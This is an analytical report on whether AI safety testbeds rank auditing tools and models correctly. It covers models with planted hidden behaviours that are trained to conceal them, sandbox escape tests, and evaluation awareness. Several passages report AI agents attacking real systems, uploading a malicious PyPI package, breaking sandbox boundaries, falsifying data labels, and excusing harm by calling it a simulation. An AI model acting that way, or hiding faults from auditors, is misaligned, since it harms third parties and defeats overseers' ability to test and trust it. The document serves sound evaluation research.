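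The target setting is a model that developed a fault by accident and perhaps conceals it. None of the studies below had a set of such models, so none could measure rank preservation directly. They can only show whether the tools rank in the same order on organisms built in different ways. If two kinds of organism produce different rankings for a pair of tools, at least one ranking is wrong for any given target, but matching rankings could also both be wrong.

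### Three reasons to build a model organism

Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), a note from a research team that studies models' motivations, endorses dividing model organisms into three types.

| Type | How researchers make it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | They make the fault as hard to find or remove as they can | A safety measure that works here should also work on an easier real case |
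| Natural | They make a plausible change to a realistic training process and watch what happens | Training of this kind can produce the fault |
| Constructed | They train directly for the fault, by whatever means work | A real system with this fault would behave in a similar way |

One natural organism is a model that learns from narrowly harmful examples and then misbehaves in unrelated situations. A constructed organism might be a model that researchers train to scheme towards a goal. Findings from a constructed organism are more convincing if organisms from several independent training processes behave alike.

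None of these claims is about which of two tools ranks higher. To rank tools correctly, an organism must be realistic in any respect that affects one tool more than another, but it doesn't have to be difficult to audit.

### How AuditBench compares tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built the largest of these comparisons, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in the open model Llama 3.3 70B, which plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain conversations.

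The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Although this second set's training included no demonstrations, these models showed the behaviour when told they were PRISM-4.

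Many of the models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would make an audit too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore collected conversations in which a model had admitted to it and rewrote the answers to remove the admission. They trained some models to imitate the rewritten answers (SFT) and others with KTO, which also makes the original admissions less likely. The KTO models admitted to the behaviour less. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training against admissions, there are four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

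The auditor is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens, then names ten behaviours the model might have. The audit succeeds if an LLM judge finds the planted behaviour among the ten. The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, so each configuration's overall success rate comes from 896 audits.

| Configuration | What the agent can do besides ordinary chat | Success |
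|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Have a helper model write up to 100 openings, which the target continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Have the helper set up conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Have the helper write questions and the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Default agent | Nothing | 35.5% |
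| The same three tools without the helper | Write the openings and first words itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Read summaries of 50 earlier automated conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Compare normal answers with answers after a push towards honesty | 22.3% |

Five of the tools use the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Honesty steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations while the model writes. Another steering tool adds a pattern that makes an admission more likely. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features with short labels, such as one for government regulation. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into the words they would favour if they came from the end. An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary language.

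### Where the order changes

Some models were harder to audit with almost any tool. The average success rate was 51.3% on models trained on documents and then with SFT, but 22.2% on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. The drop varied widely between tools, so their ranking could change too.

| How the model was trained | Five activation-based tools, on average, against the default agent | Scaffolded text completion |
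|---|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | 6.7 points better (46.9% against 40.2%) | 86.6% |
| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% |
| Conversations, then SFT | Less than a point apart | About 31%, averaged with the row below |
| Conversations, then KTO | 3.8 points worse | See above |

The 31% can be calculated from the overall rate because all four types had the same number of audits. Scaffolded text completion therefore scored high overall because of the half of the models that learned from documents. On the models trained on conversations and KTO, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

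A team that picks scaffolded text completion because of its 46-point lead on one type of model may lose little by using it on the hardest type, where no tool is much better. But the team will gain far less than it expected, perhaps too little to justify using the tool. Adding an activation-based tool improved the average result on one type of model but worsened it on two others, so the ranking of setups with and without it reversed.

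The evidence for that reversal is weaker, because a fall of three or four points could be chance. Each tool's rate on one type comes from 224 audits, which gives a standard error of about three points if the audits are independent. The average also combines tools with different results. On the document models with SFT, honesty steering was 11 points worse than the default agent, so the other four activation-based tools must have averaged about 51%.

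Reversals between behaviours are much clearer. The agent with Petri identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for the default agent. But the default agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, compared with only 37 for the agent with Petri. Petri's conversations ran over several turns, which probably helped to expose deference. Its standard scenarios mostly give the model chances to commit serious sabotage, so they rarely involve animals. Which agent does better overall depends on how many behaviours of each kind the benchmark contains.

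### A cheap test inside the testbed

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used two cheaper tests to develop their tools. In one, a language model was given a tool's output on a fixed set of prompts and had to name ten possible behaviours without questioning the target. In the other, a judge was given the planted behaviour and decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. These tests are a testbed for the agent, which, with its 56 models, is itself a testbed for real audits.

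Tools that did well on the cheap tests often failed to help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three causes.

The agent might not use the tool it is given. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. Scaffolded text completion reliably revealed some behaviours in document models, but the agent with the plain version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. The cheap test couldn't detect this problem because it always ran the tool.

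A tool can also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did by default. In half of these audits it pursued ideas from the summaries, such as a drive for self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

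Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out what the behaviour is. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found relevant features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The gap affected which tools reached the full comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried steering patterns based on personas, such as a paranoid character, but dropped them because they did worse than honesty steering on a cheap test. The agent then did worse with honesty steering than with no tool. Because the agent never used the persona patterns, nobody knows whether the cheap test ranked the two correctly.

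The size of the gap also depends on the auditor. Haiku is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help. If so, the plain tools could match the scaffolded ones, and the ranking would change without any change to the organisms.

### The same quirk, planted in seven ways

AuditBench's models differ in how strongly they show their behaviours, so a tool may do better on some models only because their behaviour is more obvious. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this difference in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 model organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each. The planted quirks were harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

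Six of the seven training recipes added the quirk to a finished model through conversations, documents or DPO, each with and without unrelated text. The seventh, integrated DPO, put the quirk into the preference data from the base model's own training, where it made up less than 2.5% of the examples. This is closer to how a fault might arise by accident. The researchers adjusted the training until each quirk appeared about equally often across the recipes, with most versions within six percentage points of the integrated one.

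They then tried activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and its variant the Jacobian lens, which works better in a network's early layers. They mostly applied these tools to the difference between the organism's activations and those of a model without the quirk.

Some organisms were harder for all the tools. Integrated DPO had the lowest or second-lowest score with activation oracles and steering in almost every comparison. Distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of a quirky one, made the quirk even harder to find. Activation oracles identified it 41.1% of the time in the original organisms but only 16.3% in the distilled ones, and the other tools showed similar trends. These results suggest that existing organisms make every tool look too good, but they don't show that the ranking is wrong.

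The order of the recipes also differed between tools, which is a more serious problem for a ranking. If one tool scores higher on recipe X than on Y, and another does the reverse, the gap between the tools must change from one recipe to the other. That change may not be large enough to reverse the tools' order, and Szablewski and colleagues can't tell whether it is, because they score the tools on different scales. An activation oracle's score is the share of correct identifications, while a lens's score is the total probability it gives to words related to the quirk.

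Their numbers allow one comparison on a common scale, between the logit lens at layers 14 and 15 of the OLMo network. This is in effect a choice between two versions of the same tool.

| Quirk and recipe | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines, integrated DPO | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Submarines, DPO with unrelated text | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Submarines, DPO alone | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Submarines, conversations with unrelated text | 0.008 | 0.162 |
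| Submarines, conversations alone | 0.003 | 0.687 |
| Cakes, integrated DPO | 0.002 | 0 |
| Cakes, documents with unrelated text | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| Cakes, documents alone | 0.004 | 0.024 |

Layer 15 is better than layer 14 for all five submarine organisms, so the order of the two versions holds even though the size of the advantage ranges from 1.3-fold to about 200-fold. For the cake quirk, layer 15 is better for the organisms trained on documents, but layer 14 is better for integrated DPO. That reversal may be noise, since both probabilities for integrated DPO are tiny.

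Chance differences in training probably don't explain the recipe's effect. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake organisms with the data in two other orders, most scores barely changed. But they did this only for the cake quirk, which the tools seldom detected. Changing the base model sometimes affected which recipes were easiest for the tools. Sparse autoencoders scored above the estimated noise on only one of twelve organisms, so a ranking that includes this tool would mean little here.

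The study shows that the choice of recipe can change the gaps between tools, but it doesn't show how often that choice changes their order. It also used small models with harmless quirks, so it is unclear whether the effect is as large for a 70-billion-parameter model that conceals a dangerous habit.

### Does an organism's general quality matter?

Training a fault into a model can damage its other abilities. *How to train your model organism* examines whether this damage affects what auditing tools find. The paper compares each model organism with its base model on general knowledge, conversation quality and reasoning style, and checks whether the organism's activations reveal the topic it was trained on.

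They applied these checks to 19 of the Lottery organisms and reran two tools. The logit lens, applied to the organism alone, detected the quirk more easily in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (ρ = 0.76). Activation oracles showed no clear relation (ρ = −0.31, with a margin of error that includes zero). If both results hold, building healthier organisms would raise the logit lens's score without raising the oracles'.

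There are two reasons for caution. DPO organisms did better than the others on both general knowledge and the logit lens, so the training method may account for most of the correlation. When the original study used the lens without a comparison model, the probabilities it found were all below 0.001, so a tool can improve several times over and still be of no use to an auditor.

The same researchers then built 163 organisms, each with one of three biases when answering medical questions: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or recommending low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor questioned each organism, with or without an activation-based tool, and a judge scored the auditor's conclusion from 1 to 5.

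Honesty steering, the Jacobian lens and a sparse autoencoder all improved the audits of the racial bias. On the age bias, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In one case, the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the question. The auditor then looked for over-prescription of lithium and never tested the effect of the patient's age, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. So whether steering ranks above using no tool depends on the planted bias, even when all the organisms come from the same base model.

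An organism's quality did not consistently predict how many relevant words the Jacobian lens returned. For the racial bias, the lens returned more relevant words from organisms that answered medical questions better, but for the gender bias it returned fewer from organisms that were better at conversation. These are correlations, and *How to train your model organism* doesn't claim that quality causes the difference.

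### Faults with an exact description

A judge has to decide whether an auditor's description of a habit such as flattery is close enough to the truth. Toy networks avoid this problem because a researcher can generate activations by adding up known components, then check whether a sparse autoencoder recovers each of them. But this test may favour the autoencoder whose assumptions best match how the researcher generated the data, and a language model's activations may not follow those assumptions.

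A compromise is to train a real language model to follow an exact rule. *How to train your model organism* uses Pando, a public collection of such models. Each model gets a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether to buy it, following a hidden decision tree up to four levels deep. An agent sees ten of the model's decisions and a tool's output, then writes down a rule. A second agent uses this rule to predict 90 more decisions, and the tool's score is the share it predicts correctly.

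Even this precise score can mislead. Across 80 organisms, six of the nine tools seemed to do better when the organism had kept more of its general abilities. One of the six was a baseline that saw only the ten decisions, all of which followed the rule, so the organism's other abilities could not have affected its result. The difficulty of the rule caused the correlations. Simple rules were easier for every tool to find, and training them in did less damage to the organism's general abilities. Once the researchers allowed for difficulty, the correlations disappeared.

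To remove this shared effect, they retrained each organism with DPO on the same rule, which restored much of its lost quality. They then compared the change in quality with the change in each tool's score. The logit lens's score tended to rise most in the organisms whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most. Differences in quality explained 25% of the variation in the lens's improvement, beyond what the depth of the tree explained. Circuit tracing, which maps how features inside the network influence one another, also showed a link, but that link could depend on a single organism. The other seven tools showed no reliable link. Damage therefore seems to affect some tools more than others, though the study doesn't report whether any two tools swapped places in the ranking.

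Pando also shows that useful test cases are hard to choose. In 32 of the 80 organisms, the tree reduces to a question about one property of the car, such as its age. All nine tools recovered the rule perfectly in one of these, so that organism could not be used to rank them. On a harder rule, five runs of the same tool on the same organism scored between 47% and 87%. The researchers ran every test five times and dropped the best and worst results, but a team that ran each tool once could easily get the order wrong.

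### Leaked training data

An organism can also reveal its planted behaviour in a way that a real model wouldn't. Arcadia Alignment tested versions of the AuditBench models made from Qwen, a smaller open model. Those trained on documents sometimes repeated material from them when asked about something else. For example, when asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, a model with the flattery behaviour said it was PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise.

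Of 18,584 completions, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as a fact. This implies that about 3% of all completions revealed the behaviour unprompted. Scaffolded text completion collects up to 100 completions at a time, so a full batch would contain about three such leaks. This may partly explain why the tool did so well on document models, although its 86.6% comes from the Llama versions, which may leak at a different rate.

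Arcadia Alignment also argued that many model organisms are "fried", meaning that training has damaged them in ways unrelated to the planted fault. Most had less consistent preferences and followed instructions less well than their base models. One Qwen model from AuditBench used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Two replies disputed parts of this. One of AuditBench's developers explained that they had deliberately trained the models without reasoning and in a new format, which probably caused the reasoning failures. The developer added that all the core results came from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence for damage was weak, because general knowledge had fallen very little and a model that has learned to speak like a poet will naturally follow some instructions less well. They suggested that the real problem is that the planted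 behaviours are too conspicuous for a test of auditing tools.

That narrower criticism is enough to put the ranking in doubt, as a further reply shows. A group of independent researchers described a tool that makes an organism produce many completions, then ranks them by how much more probable they are under the organism than under a trusted reference model. Text from the organism's special training ranks highest. Across many public organisms, the top 10 or 100 completions often revealed the planted behaviour, and sometimes copied the training data word for word. On AuditBench, an auditor with this tool had an average detection rate of 73%, higher than with any other tool tested there, and found nearly all the behaviours in the document models.

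The tool's developers warn that future deceptive models would not leak this way. If they are right, AuditBench's top-ranked tool relies on a flaw in the testbed, much as some navigation models relied on sliding along simulated walls. Leaving out the document models may not solve this, because the developers found similar leaks in many other model organisms, including some with hidden triggers.

Such flaws are hard to notice from success rates alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found one in an early version of their KTO models by scanning 11,060 audit transcripts. In about a fifth of them, the model went on to write the user's next message after its own answer. The cause was a mistake in the training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. This could have distorted the results of user sampling in particular, because that tool makes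 the model write as the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

The leak-based tool's developers suggest that new organisms for testing audits should have to resist it. That would remove the advantage they found, but an organism that resists the tool could still have other flaws that favour a different one.

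## Do sandbox tests rank agents as real use would?

In a sandbox test, researchers give an agent a job among invented files, accounts and colleagues, tempt it to misbehave and count how often it does. Building a working copy of every tool is slow, so researchers often have a second language model simulate the tools, as Ruan and colleagues did in 2023 with a sandbox called ToolEmu. When the agent issues a command, the second model writes a plausible output for the tool. Researchers can therefore test whether an agent would delete a company's database without building one.

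OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on hard hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked targets outside the exercise, for instance by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

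A small change to the scenario cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%. Agents may also rank differently in a sandbox than in real use, because real use contains different tasks and temptations, and because some agents may recognise the test and behave differently.

### Different temptations, different rankings

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

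The pre-release tests had not predicted this. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as about equal to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of every other earlier Claude model. None of the tests had combined a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution with mixed evidence about whether the setting was real.

Anthropic then built sandboxes that did. In one, the agent had to find hidden text that it could reach only by going outside the permitted targets. In another, it had to finish coding jobs that were impossible unless it probed or broke the sandbox's boundary. The table shows how often each model misbehaved.

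| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to escape in the coding jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |

Mythos 5 did worst in the hacking exercise, at more than twice the rate of Opus 4.8. The two sandboxes also rank the models differently from each other, although both measure willingness to cross boundaries to finish a task. Half of the 28 pairs of models change order between the columns, and Spearman's ρ is 0. Some of the reversals in the middle of the rankings may be noise, but Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ by more than 20 points in each column, in opposite directions. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely these tests order its models, because the results depend on the details of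 the automated auditor that runs each scenario.

Tests built from real incidents can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. Anthropic cut the transcripts of the real incidents just before a harmful step and let other models choose what to do next. On Mythos 5's transcript, Opus 5 backed off every time, more often than Opus 4.6. On the transcript of an internal research model, Opus 4.6 backed off about 85% of the time and Opus 5 almost never did.

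### Replaying real conversations

One remedy is to take the test's content from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a then-unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. The same LLM grader counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in the model's real conversations, giving a paired measurement.

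The researchers compared replay with an older test made of hard prompts, which are real prompts that had led models to misbehave. Each comparison covers one kind of misbehaviour in two successive models, so the share of comparisons a test gets right is its pairwise decision accuracy. Replay got the direction of change right in 20 of 27 comparisons and the hard prompts in 16. In the 13 comparisons where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 and the hard prompts in 7.

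The table gives four of the 27 cases. Rates after release and in replay are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour and models | After release | Replay | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |
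| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |

Both tests ranked the models correctly on hate and in reverse order on sexual content. Only the hard prompts reversed the order on violent wrongdoing. On extremism, no model failed a hard prompt, so the test could not rank them, and Williams and colleagues count all three such ties as errors. Without the ties, replay's lead shrinks to 17 of 24 pairs ranked correctly, against 16 for the hard prompts, and to 9 of 10 against 7 for the larger changes. Replay is still more useful, because a test that every model passes cannot help anyone choose between them, but the evidence that it reverses fewer pairs is weak.

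Tests built from old failures can also favour new models. Each prompt was collected because an earlier model failed on it, while a new model may fail on prompts that nobody has collected yet. OpenAI gives a similar reason for older models' low scores on its attack-resistance tests, whose prompts came from programs instructed to defeat past models.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked five OpenAI models by replaying about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the order with that in real use. The average ρ over 18 kinds of misbehaviour was 0.57, which is well above chance but low enough that someone using the ranking could easily choose the wrong model. For the six kinds most relevant to agents, the errors in the predicted rates were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Old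 chats contain little work with tools, so the method is weakest for agents, which are also where a sandbox is most needed.

Across 11 models from several companies, the same conversations ranked 53 of 55 pairs in the same order as the auditing tool Petri did with its invented high-stakes scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. If so, their agreement is little evidence of which model is most likely to sabotage its operators.

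### Replaying an agent's work

An agent's work is harder to replay because the new model may issue commands that the old one never did. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. The model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A second model, used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

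Poorly simulated tools may distort forecasts more than outdated conversations do. The largest error in the ChatGPT study concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so a team relying on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall, when in fact it tripled. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, which engineers can probably reduce.

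OpenAI used the method to compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 54,218 coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That gap is too large to be chance, but part of it may exist because the monitor used the models' written reasoning as some of its evidence, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. Astra did worse than Sol on one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials.

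### When an agent recognises the test

Even a sandbox with the right tasks can produce the wrong order through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose that method X produces an agent that misbehaves in 10% of cases when it sees no sign of a test, and method Y one that misbehaves in 15%. X's agent recognises 10% of tests and Y's recognises 80%. If both always behave well in the tests they recognise, the sandbox shows

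X: 90% × 10% = 9%,

Y: 20% × 15% = 3%.

In real use, assuming neither agent mistakes it for a test, X misbehaves 10% of the time and Y 15%. The team adopts Y because it looked three times as safe in the sandbox, and gets 50% more misbehaviour than it would have had with X.

More generally, let m be an agent's rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test, a the share of tests it recognises, and t its rate in those. Then

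sandbox rate = (1 − a) × m + a × t.

If t is zero and X is unchanged, the order flips once Y's agent recognises more than 40% of tests, because at 40% Y's rate is 60% × 15% = 9%, the same as X's.

### How often do models recognise tests?

The answer depends heavily on the method of measurement. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use, and separately searched its reasoning for remarks about an alignment test. Reward hacking, in the last row, means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

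| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% |

Replay largely avoids the problem, since the model rarely took replayed conversations for tests. For the reward-hacking tests, a could range from about 1% to 100%. A model may be able to spot a test when asked but not consider the question while it works, or it may notice the test without mentioning it in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

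Models also differ in how well they distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to do this and measured the chance that a model gives a random test a higher "this is a test" score than a random real transcript, where 0.5 is guessing. The results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. A comparison between a new model and its predecessor is therefore especially prone to the error in the worked example. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also found that the ranking of models by test awareness can change depending on which model produced the real-use transcripts.

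Remarks in the models' reasoning also support this. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort, and in 50.6% of Astra's at the highest effort. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Sonnet 5 than in its earlier models.

Such figures can show how much unspoken awareness would overturn a result. In one of Apollo's sandboxes, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. For Astra to be as bad as Sol when it doesn't recognise a test, it would have had to recognise more than 99.5% of its runs as tests. That seems extreme next to the 50.6%, but GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of every set of conventional tests when asked. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

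An outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because it so often remarked that it was being tested, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). For the same reason, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from a set of blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). More realistic sandboxes may not solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many dangerous tasks are not yet given to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test however convincing the details are.

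### What happens when researchers suppress recognition?

Researchers can try to remove a model's awareness that it is being tested, usually by steering its activations, and then run the test again. In an experiment described by Longterm Wiki, this cut stated awareness from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that steering Claude Mythos Preview against awareness made it cooperate more with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

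*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found no increase in self-preservation when it suppressed test awareness in two models. In one of them, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, steering towards awareness lowered the self-preservation score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Both results fit the formula. Test awareness improves this model's behaviour, but words that suggest awareness appeared in only 0.8% of its normal answers, so there was little awareness to remove.

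These experiments show how misbehaviour changes within a model, which is not enough to tell whether two models swap ranks. Ranking models after suppression would also require the technique to work equally well on every model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to produce a marker in tests. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, while telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. Steering its activations also worked less well than the prompts.

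The most direct check on a ranking comes from comparing Astra and Sol on replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, compared with 53% before. In the worked example, dropping the recognised cases would restore the true rates of 10% and 15%. Here it left the order unchanged, but it cannot remove awareness that a model leaves out of its reasoning. Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the tasks for the two models to be equally prone to severe misbehaviour, if recognition always prevented such misbehaviour and Sol recognised only the 2.8%.

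### Models that wrongly assume a simulation

So far, recognising a test has made agents behave better, but in the hacking incidents, believing that nothing was real went with worse behaviour. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave the first account of these incidents, in which the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise.

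By September Anthropic considered that reading too generous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool outputs without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to see them as signs of a real system. When researchers edited the transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. A remark that "this is a simulation" may therefore be an excuse, and counting such remarks is a poor measure of what a model has recognised.

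The later sandbox results have the same difficulty. In every hacking-exercise run that caused severe harm, the model treated the environment or the people in it as fake. Mythos 5 took the whole environment for a simulation in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Some of these conclusions were correct, since the sandbox was a simulation.

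If agents behave worse in tests they recognise, t is larger than m and the sandbox can make a good agent look bad. Suppose X and Y misbehave in 10% and 15% of unrecognised cases, as before, but both misbehave in 40% of the tests they recognise. If X recognises 80% of tests and Y recognises 10%, their misbehaviour rates in the sandbox are 34% for X and 17.5% for Y. X is still the better choice for real use, provided it can tell real use from a test.

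Mythos 5 did not reliably tell real surroundings from simulated ones. An agent that mistakes real surroundings for fake ones may behave much the same in both, in which case its high rate of misbehavior in the sandbox is good reason to expect misbehavior in real use. Anthropic suggests that training may encourage this mistake, because many training environments are simulations. There are too few real incidents, and the models' opportunities to misbehave differed too much, to check whether the sandbox ranks the other models correctly.

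### When shared awareness leaves the order intact

A defender of sandbox rankings can reply that awareness doesn't matter if every method's agent has it. The formula shows when this is true. If two agents have the same a and the same t, then

gap in the sandbox = (1 − a) × gap in unrecognised cases.

If both agents recognise 80% of tests and always behave well in those, X misbehaves in 2% of tests and Y in 3%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from five points to one. With 500 runs of each agent, the chance of getting the order wrong rises from less than 1% to about 16%. If both agents recognise every test, the sandbox cannot rank them.

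Models are most likely to recognize a test equally well when the methods being compared make only small changes to the same model, but a team still has to check. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that training models to be more sycophantic, meaning more eager to please, made them better at detecting signs of a test. A training method can therefore change how well a model recognizes tests as a side effect.

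The sandbox can also rank agents wrongly when they recognise tests equally often but respond differently. Suppose that X and Y both recognise 80% of tests, and Y behaves well in those while X treats them as a game and misbehaves in 10%. The sandbox then shows 10% for X and 3% for Y, which is again the wrong order. Anthropic found both kinds of difference in the hacking exercise. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion.

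## What happens to a ranking once methods are optimised against it?

Most of the agreement figures so far come from methods that nobody designed for the testbed. Once a team trusts a testbed, it tries a change, keeps it if the score rises, and tries another. This search produces methods that weren't in any validation panel, and it selects for whatever raises the score, including changes that exploit the testbed's mistakes. This is how the navigation models came to slide along simulated walls.

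To see the effect on a ranking, write

testbed score = target score + bonus,

where the bonus is what a method gains from the testbed's peculiarities. In this invented example, a team validates a testbed on methods A to D and then finds X and Y by search.

| Method | Target score | Bonus | Testbed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| D | 70 | 1 | 71 |
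| X | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Y | 55 | 35 | 90 |

The testbed ranks A to D in the correct order. After the search it puts Y first, and a team that adopts Y does 17 points worse than it would with X. The testbed still orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, so the overall agreement looks respectable.

The correlation can fall much further if a search yields many such methods. Suppose that target scores on the panel have a standard deviation of 10, and that bonuses vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Then

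r = 10/√(10² + 2²) = 0.98.

Suppose the search then yields methods of similar quality, with a standard deviation of 3, whose bonuses have a standard deviation of 10. Now

r = 3/√(3² + 10²) = 0.29.

If the scores are normally distributed, pairwise decision accuracy drops from 94% to 59%, although the testbed itself hasn't changed.

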